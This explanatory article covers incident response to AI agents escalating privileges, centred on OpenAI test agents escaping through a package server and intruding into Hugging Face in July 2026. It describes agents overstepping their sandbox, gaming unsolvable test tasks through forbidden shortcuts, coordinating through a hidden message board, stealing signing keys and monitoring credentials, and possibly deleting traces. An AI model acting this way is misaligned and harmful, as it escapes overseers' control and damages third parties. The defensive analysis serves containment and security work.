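# Interrupting an AI agent partway through privilege escalation

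## What does it mean to interrupt an agent partway through?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and chooses its own next steps. An agent that breaks into a computer system usually gains access in steps. For example, it might find a password on one machine, use it to log in to a second, and find something there that gives it much wider access. Interrupting the agent partway through means stopping it after it has gained some access but before it gains the rest. This is part of incident response, the area of computer security that deals with intrusions already under way. The problem was hypothetical until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

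### A chain of four steps

Here is an invented example. A company has a server, machine A, that converts files its customers upload. An agent has found a flaw in the conversion software and can run commands on A, though only with the few rights that the software itself has. Then it does the following:

1. It reads a settings file on A and finds a token, which the conversion software uses to fetch files from a storage server, machine B.
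2. It uses the token to reach B and run commands there.
3. On B it finds an administrator's key, which somebody copied there a year ago to fix a problem and then forgot.
4. With the key it creates an account of its own, with an administrator's rights and a password that nobody at the company knows.

The token and the key are both credentials. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer system, such as a password or certificate. The system checks only the credential, not who presents it, so anyone with the administrator's key gets the administrator's rights. A token is a credential that a system issues for limited use, usually with an expiry time. The limits are often looser than they need to be. The conversion software only had to fetch files from B, but its token also allows it to run commands there. Without that extra permission, the agent would have had a much harder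 time getting past step 1. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists over-broad tokens as the typical weakness behind attacks through cloud services, and lateral movement as one of the results.

Step 2 is lateral movement, in which the agent uses its access to one machine or account to reach others. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in the catalogues of attack and defence methods published by the US non-profit MITRE, notes that an intruder who moves with legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be harder to spot than one who installs software to do it. B's records for step 2 would show the conversion software logging in, as it does every day.

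Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than the intruder first obtained or was granted. It happens at step 3, when an agent with a file converter's rights obtains an administrator's. Persistence is anything an intruder leaves behind that lets it return after defenders remove it, which is the purpose of the account from step 4. MITRE notes that the two often overlap, and the new account is an example of both because it has high rights and will remain in place. Neither term implies malice. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded the agent in the July intrusion "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

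A foothold is any machine, account or process inside the system that the intruder can use. Machine A is a foothold from the start, machine B becomes one at step 2, and the new account becomes one at step 4.

The model normally runs on someone else's servers, not on A or B. The command channel is the route that carries its instructions to the compromised machines and the results back. Results that travel back over the internet are part of the company's egress, the traffic that leaves an environment for the outside. Once the text of the token has gone out through the command channel, a copy exists outside the company, and wiping machine A doesn't delete it.

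So where could the company cut the agent off, and what would the agent still have at each point?

| When the company steps in | What the agent holds | What the company must do to take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Commands on A | Remove the agent from A and fix the flaw |
| After step 1 | Also a copy of the token | Also revoke the token |
| After step 2 | Also commands on B | Also remove the agent from B |
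| After step 3 | Also a copy of the administrator's key | Also replace the key everywhere it works |
| After step 4 | Also an account of its own | Also find and delete the account |

The list only gets longer, and measures that would have been enough early on stop being enough. Revocation means making a credential stop working before it expires. If the company revokes the token right after step 1, the agent loses its way into B, but revoking it after step 3 does almost nothing, because the agent now has a better credential that does not depend on the token. The value of segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to others, also depends on timing. A barrier between A and B is very useful before step 2, but after step 3 its usefulness depends on where else the administrator's key works.

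The company can also act only on what it knows. Detection latency is the time between an intruder's action and a defender learning of it. Suppose an alert about the token reaches the security staff half an hour after step 1, when the agent has already finished step 4. The staff revoke the token, see the odd traffic between A and B stop, and close the case, but the agent still has its account.

It would be worse if the agent had found a signing key on B. A signing key is the secret a system uses to issue tokens, so anyone who holds it can make valid new ones. Even if the company revoked every token it knew of, the agent could make another. The company would have to replace the key, which would also invalidate legitimate users' tokens.

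A cluster is a group of machines that administrators manage together, usually through software called Kubernetes. An administrator's rights over the cluster effectively extend to every machine in it, so one credential can replace many separate steps in a privilege escalation.

### Containment, eradication and recovery

Responders divide their work on an intrusion into containment, eradication and recovery. Containment means stopping the intruder from gaining or doing more, before anyone has fully removed its access. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, describes it as preventing the expansion of an incident. Eradication means removing every foothold, credential and means of return the intruder has, and closing the flaws it used to get in. Recovery means restoring the systems to normal operation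 and checking that they work. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), an announcement from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also treats containment and "eviction" as separate phases.

After step 4 in the example, the company could contain the agent fairly quickly by disconnecting A and B from the network and suspending the token, the key and the new account. The agent can then get no further, but everything it made or found still exists, and so does the flaw in the conversion software. If somebody reconnects A because customers are complaining, the agent can get back in. Eradication is the slower job of replacing the key, deleting the account, fixing the flaw and removing whatever the agent left on the two machines. After that, the company can rebuild A and B and put them back into service.

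The boundaries between these categories are a little unclear. NIST counts changing passwords as recovery, but it makes more sense to count it as eradication, because an intruder who knows a password still has access. The order matters too. Rollback, which returns a system to its state before the intruder changed it, is one way to recover. But last week's backup of B contains the forgotten administrator's key, and if nobody has replaced that key, the rollback puts a working credential back where the agent found it.

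Suppose that at step 3 a staff member notices a strange command searching through B's files and kills it. Dehghantanha describes the agent's loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating its state, repeated until the agent has met its goal, run out of budget or refused to continue. The killed command returns to that loop as an error message or as no answer, and the agent then issues another command. The staff have not contained the agent, because it can still log in to B with the token. They also have not removed any foothold or credential, or restored anything.

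MITRE's *Evict* lists 19 techniques for removing an intruder from a network. It has separate entries for terminating a process, ending the active sessions of a compromised account, revoking a credential and deleting a file, because each removes something that the others leave in place. Locking an account also has its own entry, because a lock is temporary.

Waiting at the first sign of trouble can be useful, because an intruder that does not know it is being watched will go on revealing what it holds. The staff who revoked the token and closed the case might have found the account if they had watched for longer. NIST recognises the practice of diverting an intruder into a monitored environment to gather evidence, but warns that an attacker "could escalate unauthorized access or compromise other systems" during the delay. With an agent, the harm from that delay grows quickly.

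### Who is in a position to stop it

Which of these measures a defender can use depends on whether the defender runs the agent or owns the system under attack.

The operator is whoever runs the agent. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and many runs of the same model can be active at once. The operator can end one run or all of them, or take the model out of use altogether. After the July intrusion, only OpenAI could take the research prototype involved out of use, and it reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

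But halting an agent removes nothing from the systems it has already entered. In the invented chain, if the operator ended the run after step 4, the account would keep its administrator's rights, and any other run that had the password could use it. The same is true when an agent stops on its own. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares several incidents from 2026, including a test in which Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real organisations, in one case with a password it had guessed. Google said that the model stopped each time, but it stopped after getting in, and a guessed password keeps working until its owner changes it.

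The system owner is the company in the example, or any organisation whose machines the agent has entered. It can revoke credentials, cut network paths and rebuild machines, but it cannot halt the model and may not know whom to ask. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had rebuilt machines and revoked credentials but still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. A system owner also has trouble telling when an intrusion is over. If the agent goes quiet, the measures may have worked, the operator may have ended the run for its own reasons, or the agent may be active elsewhere through an account that nobody has found.

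The operator and the system owner also have different information. An operator that keeps complete logs can look up which credentials its agent read and what it did with them, while the system owner has to work this out from traces on its own machines. But the system owner knows what each credential gives access to, so neither can finish the job properly without the other. Raftari warns of a responsibility gap when the model's provider, the evaluator, the infrastructure operator and a human approver share the decisions, so that no one is clearly responsible for preventing harm.

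In the mixed case, a company's own agent misuses credentials that the company properly gave it. The company is both operator and system owner, so it has every tool on both lists. But it has no obvious break-in to detect, because the credentials are valid and the agent is supposed to be there, and the misuse may look much like the agent's normal work. OpenAI describes an example from May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. It had given its agents shared credentials for an internal server so that they could fetch software packages, and the agents used those credentials, without needing an exploit, to leave messages for one another on the server.

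Such an agent may also start further along the chain. The version of MITRE's *Lateral Movement* for AI systems says that agents "commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts". An agent that already has a legitimate login on B can skip the first two steps. And if many agents share one credential, the company cannot revoke it for a misbehaving agent without stopping the rest, which is awkward to do on suspicion alone.

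### What changes when the intruder is an agent

Human intruders could carry out every step of the invented chain, and they have been doing this sort of thing for decades. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the July intrusion as familiar moves carried out with new speed and autonomy. The difference is how much time defenders have to respond between moves.

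To interrupt the chain, defenders have to detect the activity, decide what to do and have their measure take effect before the agent's next gain. In an invented example, an alert takes five minutes to arrive, a person takes ten to read it and decide, and the revocation takes another five to reach every system, for a total of twenty minutes. By then, a human intruder who needs an hour for each step has not yet reached B, but an agent that needs three minutes for each step created its account eleven minutes ago. Raftari calls this problem intervention latency, and concludes that for consequential actions the control has to pause the agent before it crosses the boundary, because an alert afterwards comes too late to prevent anything.

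Interrupting an agent takes more work when several runs are going in parallel. While one run is reading the token on A, another may be trying a different flaw on a different server, and if the runs can pass messages, a credential that one finds is soon available to all. The company then learns little about the other runs by shutting out one.

Agents do not get tired or bored either. Much of everyday security depends on attacks being tedious. A person looking for a forgotten key among the ten thousand files on B will probably give up, but an agent can read them all. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says the July intruder did not pause between phases or tire of failed attempts. But all that activity gives defenders something to look for, and the SANS Internet Storm Center advises them to watch for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless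 human".

An agent can also replace a failed path quickly. If the company blocks the connection between A and B, a human intruder may need days to find another way in. An agent gets an error message and can try an alternative on the next pass through its loop. A partial measure may still be worth taking, but the company should expect it to delay the agent by only minutes and should have the next measure ready.

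Lee adds that the agent leaves behind evidence "it partly invented". The staff who have to list what the agent holds may find notes and code on B that describe access it never had. Lee thinks most playbooks, the written procedures that responders follow for a given kind of incident, assume an intruder who pauses, tires and leaves accurate traces. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem that the article promotes and tells readers to discount the enthusiasm accordingly.

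## Why did OpenAI's first attempt to contain its agents fail?

OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also owned the research machines they broke into first to reach the internet, so it could act as both operator and system owner. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its servers. It came close to stopping them by revoking their credentials and rebuilding the server, but then it restarted the same tests, and the agents were back on the internet within two days. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, which gives times in UTC.

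### The package server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each run had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the agent could run commands but had no direct internet access. Software work often requires packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public sites, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server from the company JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet and cached a copy for the next agent that needed it.

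For this to work, the sandboxes had to reach Artifactory, and Artifactory had to reach the internet. OpenAI also gave many of the runs the same Artifactory credential. This design is reasonable, and safer than letting thousands of sandboxes download things for themselves. But it let agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart read and write on the same machine, which had the internet connection they lacked. An agent that could get Artifactory to fetch something other than a package was effectively online.

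The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the server dates from 20 April. Agents began leaving messages for one another there on 12 May, starting with a request for a missing file, and the server became a message board. At 18:24 on 26 May, agents got Artifactory to contact an outside address for them, partly by using information from the board.

Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed both the message board activity and the forbidden internet access, but the training and testing continued. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the team decided not to halt the work or tell anyone higher up. That fits OpenAI's account, but OpenAI doesn't say what the team decided, or whether it saw a decision to make.

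### The alert of 27 June

At 20:15 on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token. By 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts. At 23:01 they downloaded a plugin to the server that would let them run commands on it, so they had gone from privilege escalation to persistence in under three hours.

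The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network port after another to see which services answer. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to get into the network. Then the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. A likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a hacking alert can look like the test working as intended. But the agents were supposed to attack the software named in their tasks, and the responders had found them working through a server that many other runs shared, which should have been enough to show that this wasn't part of the test.

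On 27 June, the agents could administer Artifactory but, as far as OpenAI can tell, had not yet run commands on it. The first confirmed use of the plugin came at 04:55 on 29 June. Stopping the agents on the 27th would have left the two accounts in place, but it would have given somebody time to check the list of administrators, which included the name "minizfe78".

The agents carried on for another week. This stage of the intrusion ended late on 4 July because their own traffic overloaded Artifactory and brought it down, not because a defender stopped them.

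### The rebuild of 5 and 6 July

On 5 July, staff trying to bring the server back found an account, plugins and configuration changes that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. They took Artifactory offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A new instance was online at 01:16 on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog that day.

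The responders quickly dealt with most of what they had found, but they left gaps, mainly because they had not found everything.

| What the agents had used | What OpenAI did about it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in renewing tokens | Blocked the vulnerable routes | Other flaws in Artifactory that nobody at OpenAI knew of |
| The shared credential | Removed it from new runs | Some functions that needed no login |
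| Their own accounts and plugins | Left them behind on the old server | Nothing |
| The message board | Wiped it, as a side effect of the rebuild | Places on the server where agents could write and others could read |
| Internet access through Artifactory | Restricted the requests that agents could make | Artifactory's own internet connection, and the sandboxes' connection to Artifactory |
| The ExploitGym runs | Paused them | The same tasks and models, ready to restart |

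The restrictions seemed to work at first. At 12:56 on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory again.

That was about 47 hours after the rebuild, but the figure flatters the repair, because the cyber evaluations were not running for most of that time. OpenAI had let three researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, date the first runs in their data to about 21:00 on 7 July. Against agents that were actually working on ExploitGym, then, the repair may have lasted only about three hours. (Their data cover only agents that used the message board at some point,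 so other runs may have started earlier.)

The message board came back the same day because agents could still create folders in the new server's cache without logging in. They wrote their messages as folder names, the first at 16:01. A second board, started at around 23:00, became the main one. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on it within three hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

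Part of OpenAI's repair worked. On 9 July, agents got the new server to issue them access tokens valid for a year, but their attempts to gain administrator's rights failed. They did not become administrators again until 13 July, when they found a different flaw. A bad patch alone therefore does not explain why the containment failed.

The bigger mistake was treating the problem as a break-in to one server. OpenAI removed the intruders' accounts, closed the hole and put the server back into service. That would have been about right for a human intruder, who would then have had to find a new way in. But these intruders came from OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI restarted ExploitGym, it launched tens of thousands of new runs in sandboxes that could reach the server, and the server could still reach the internet.

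The agents in the new runs also had just as much reason to look for a way out. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These 198, some of which are probably impossible, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An agent stuck on one could keep looking for shortcuts for days.

Wiping the board also could not undo what the main model had learned in training. Willison (2026) works through OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and dates the start of that model's training to 11 June, when the old board was in use. OpenAI confirms that the agents that found the new way to pass notes had trained while the old board and internet access existed. It also found that probing the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of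 the training runs behind the model, and that such behaviour sometimes earned a reward.

The people leading the July response don't seem to have known much of this. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them, although one team had seen board activity in May, as had the responders on 27 June. If the July team had known that agents were passing each other credentials and methods of attack, it would have had good reason to check whether the agents could still write to the new server, and a reason not to restart the tests two days later.

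### The signing key

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers about three days later. OpenAI reports no alert in that time. On 9 July an agent gained root (full control) on the virtual machine underneath its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls did block that connection, but the agent went through Artifactory instead.

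The only interruption in this period was apparently accidental. At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified outside process killed these runs, rather than that they ran out of budget. Activity dropped a lot, but other runs continued, and the stoppage didn't revoke any credentials or fix any flaws.

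A day later, at 08:46 on 13 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to run commands on Artifactory and steal its signing key. They made an administrator's token with the key, and by 09:16 they were using the token to list the server's users and permissions. Only replacing the key would have ended this access, but OpenAI didn't know it had been stolen.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

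On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, in a separate evaluation, found the stolen key. Earlier agents had left it in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in, together with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The agents that found it forged a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

So OpenAI could have ended every run involved in the theft on 13 July and still lost control of the server on 19 July. Changing the model would not have helped either. The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different later training.

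### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led to a shutdown arrived at 12:03 on 19 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Between those times, agents from more than one run made some of their largest gains inside OpenAI's systems.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by identities that belong to Artifactory |
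| 14:43 | Agents steal tokens from a compromised machine and read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a machine that hosts Artifactory, through a publicly known flaw in Linux |
| 16:35 | Agents start a program with high privileges in the cluster, and soon afterwards a second one opens a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
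| 16:50 to 17:00 | Agents take control of parts of a live ExploitGym test |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an ExploitGym task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents already had some access when the alert arrived, but they obtained the 956 secrets two hours and forty minutes later and gained root on the host machine more than an hour after that. Halting them at 12:30, for example, would probably have prevented both. Agents also gained administrator rights over the whole cluster that day and used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research systems to outside traffic.

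*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents obtained these credentials while the responders were relying on the tool and still working out what the alert meant. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them.

OpenAI doesn't give a step-by-step account of what the responders did during the five and a half hours. It says that nothing at the time connected the alert with Hugging Face, and that staff linked the alert to ExploitGym during their investigation. The responders may also have lacked a quick way to act on a suspicion. OpenAI is now developing tools that let responders find and stop evaluations by task, agent type or workload type, which suggests that this was hard to do in July.

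According to OpenAI's list of events, pods and storage that agents had created in the cluster were deleted at 17:11. (Pods are the units in which Kubernetes runs software.) OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its staff or the agents deleted them. If the agents did, they were removing traces of what they had done.

### Containment from 20 July

Stopping the active runs did not remove the access that agents had already gained. The administrator account from 16:48 on 19 July remained until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the shutdown began. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They also closed the routes agents had used to run commands on Artifactory and take over the cluster.

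The larger changes OpenAI made that day show what its first attempt had lacked two weeks earlier. On 5 and 6 July, it had repaired Artifactory and kept using it. This time it blocked access to Artifactory from the research sandboxes and later removed it from that environment altogether. It initially denied outbound network access to every workload there, blocked ExploitGym from running, and put controls in place against creating new entry points from the internet. Responders also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. These measures didn't depend on knowing every flaw in Artifactory, because blocking access to the server also kept agents from exploiting any flaws OpenAI hadn't found.

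They also stopped legitimate research, which probably helps to explain why OpenAI chose a repair on 5 July, when it thought it was dealing with one compromised server.

It is less clear whether OpenAI also invalidated every secret the agents had copied. According to Willison, OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, but its technical report doesn't state how many of the 956 secrets the company replaced, or when.

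OpenAI also discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion through the revocations. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the week in which OpenAI was unaware of its part among the main findings. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

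Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had stopped all workloads using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion, and had locked down the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic and which staff had missed in the earlier sweep.

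### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI published two accounts of the missed signals on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" in the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the post, OpenAI also admitted to weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on.

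OpenAI's explanation is partly organisational. The agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident, and recognising it required knowledge held by several teams. This explanation fits the events well. Groups of staff saw part of the problem in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but what the first two groups saw does not seem to have reached the people who had to decide about the restart. The company is now writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

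Containment also failed partly because OpenAI did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, during these evaluations. It already had systems that checked this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

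That may well be true, but it's weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so they ought to do well on this incident. Paging somebody also only helps if that person stops the run. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but the evaluation continued. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This addresses that failure more directly than better detection does.

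In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, an outside security specialist, argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". The July record largely supports him. OpenAI lists blocked routes, restricted requests and a removed credential among its mitigations of 5 and 6 July, but no additional monitoring of the server. Agents then used that server from 8 to 19 July before an alert brought in the responders.

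OpenAI's account is difficult to check from outside. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company chose its own investigators and decided what they could examine. The period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the sighting in May and the afternoon of 19 July. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI's response process was outside their remit, so their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but can't establish why staff let the tests continue. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report also has almost nothing on its employees' reasoning.

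Some of that may still become public. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a later New York Times article, from 29 September. According to the article, two employees emailed senior executives months before the intrusion to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. The article relies on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees, and the warnings were about monitoring in general, not Artifactory. But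 if the article is accurate, executives had heard about the risk of missing monitors and accepted it.

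## How did Hugging Face cut off an agent whose operator it did not know?

Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face could not stop the runs, because it didn't know whose they were. It could only act on its own machines, networks and credentials. It cut the agents off on 13 July 2026, a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's, and they don't seem to have got back in. But by then, about two and a half days after first getting into the company's production systems, the agents had administrator rights over several clusters and a copy of some of its source code.

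Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

### From one worker to the source code

The agents were looking for solutions to their ExploitGym tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might host some. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the message board inside OpenAI. Anyone with a token could upload files as its owner. Revoking the tokens was probably Hugging Face's earliest chance to hinder the agents, although an agent might have registered its own account instead.

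When somebody uploads a dataset, programs called workers on Hugging Face's servers process it automatically, for example to show its first few rows. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file that caused a worker to return the worker's settings, including credentials. Agents then used a different flaw to run commands on a worker, and eventually on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count.

The table shows how their access grew. The times when they gained access to the whole machine and the clusters come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. The other times come from OpenAI.

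| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | What would have taken it away |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Credentials from a worker's settings | Replacing those credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Commands on a worker | Fixing the flaw and rebuilding the worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Root on a whole machine | Rebuilding the machine |
| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to the company's VPN, its private network | Replacing the key and removing any device that had joined with it |
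| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator's rights over several clusters | Replacing one shared credential |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code | Nothing |

The jump at 22:43 happened because somebody had mistakenly configured a shared credential with full administrator's rights. A tool that managed access to the clusters used that credential for several of them. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, traces the later gains to one stored object that held 136 keys, including the shared credential and the VPN key. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but the agents only needed to read one badly protected object.

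They also took a signing key. On 12 July they used it to forge a token and download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks. They also had working tokens for the company's internal messaging platform, which could have exposed the eviction plan if the responders were discussing it there.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the four and a half days that began with the escape from OpenAI on 9 July. Going by noze's daily totals, the agents took about 4,900 of these before they got into Hugging Face's production systems. They took another 7,677 on 11 July. Most of the 17,600 achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56 that moved data out.

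The damage could have been worse. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent asked the cloud provider to simulate every destructive command it sent. Hatagale adds that the company's permission system separately refused every attempt to make a real change there, so the company wasn't relying on the agent's caution alone.

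### An alert at the weekend

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. A large site produces far more minor warnings than its staff can look into, so the model picks out the likely problems and the software looks for connections between them. According to Hugging Face, the connection between several such signals revealed the compromise.

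Accounts differ on whether the software then combined the signals into a recognisable attack. Hatagale writes that it did, but that it failed to raise the alert's severity and page the staff on call, which delayed them. noze reports that nothing combined the signals while the attack was under way. Both say the alert's severity was too low.

Hatagale's version fits the disclosure better. Hugging Face credits the combined signals with the discovery, and it lists among its fixes that a severe alert now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". It probably wouldn't have listed that change if its paging had worked.

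11 July was a Saturday. In its disclosure, published on a Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests people found out on Monday 13 July, the day they cut the agents off. If so, the agents were largely undisturbed over the weekend. Paging somebody on Sunday morning would have been too late to protect the clusters but would have left most of a day to protect the source code.

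The alert was also hard to judge. Hugging Face describes the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones", in timeline extracts reproduced in skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Responders had to connect weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new things.

Hugging Face also wrote in its disclosure that AI had allowed it to match the adversary's speed. That reasonably describes the later investigation, but not the response. The software may have spotted the attack quickly, but the agents were still inside on Monday.

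### Cutting the agents off

The disclosure lists the responders' measures without dates, and not necessarily in the order they took them. Together with the other accounts, it gives a rough sequence:

1. On 13 July, the security team cut the agents' network access. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 14:14 UTC that day.
2. By 16 July, responders had closed the flaws in dataset processing, revoked and replaced the credentials they knew the agents had taken, and rebuilt the compromised machines.
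3. Also by 16 July, they had begun to rotate secrets more widely as a precaution, which means replacing them whether or not there was evidence that the agents had them.

Starting with the network makes sense because the responders probably did not yet know which credentials the agents held, and a stolen credential is much less useful to an intruder that can't reach the system that accepts it. But blocking a single address would not have cut the agents off, because they had joined the VPN from outside and were passing commands through ordinary public websites.

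According to noze, the last recorded action came after the cut, but the cut probably still worked. The agents had been working from a launchpad, a server outside Hugging Face that they had taken over on 9 July from a customer of the cloud company Modal. They could presumably keep issuing commands there after the commands had stopped reaching Hugging Face.

The responders also retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while they were stopping the intrusion. A system owner normally has only the traces on its own machines, but with these logs Hugging Face could read many of the agents' commands and match them to its own records.

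The agents had spread across eleven machines and set up programs there that came back when deleted. Hatagale points out that deleting the programs would therefore not have been enough, so the machines had to be rebuilt. Lee writes in the article for SANS that rebuilding from copies known to be good also makes responders less dependent on a reconstruction of the attack, which the agent's own false notes may have distorted.

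How much Hugging Face rebuilt is less clear. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) puts it at roughly a third of the company's systems. That figure needs some caution, because the disclosure mentions only the compromised machines and gives no share.

Hugging Face also made the same privilege escalation harder to repeat, through two changes that don't depend on recognising an intruder. It tightened the rules on which programs may start in its clusters. The agents had gained root by starting a program with far more rights than a worker needs. According to noze, it also stopped programs in the clusters from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials to the machines they run on. The agents had used those credentials to pose as the machines.

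The responders then had to check whether the agents had altered anything that Hugging Face's users would download, because the agents had gained permission to change source code. On 13 July the agents modified one private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, which set off an automatic test that ran one of their commands. The proposal was closed without being merged. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it had published, and no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. But as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes, findings like these cover only the records the company reviewed.

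The eviction appears to have worked. The recovered actions stop on 13 July, and OpenAI's list of key events includes nothing against Hugging Face after that date. OpenAI didn't begin stopping its ExploitGym runs until 19 July, so agents had a little more than six days in which they might have returned. OpenAI had less success with its own server, which agents were using to reach the internet again within two days.

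But the silence may have had other causes. The agents had already downloaded the CyberGym file on 12 July, so they may have had less reason to come back. The runs with the most information about Hugging Face may also have ended. Hugging Face could not have told these possibilities apart at the time, because it could see the agents' activity only in its own systems and the logs from the launchpad.

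### The models that refused to help

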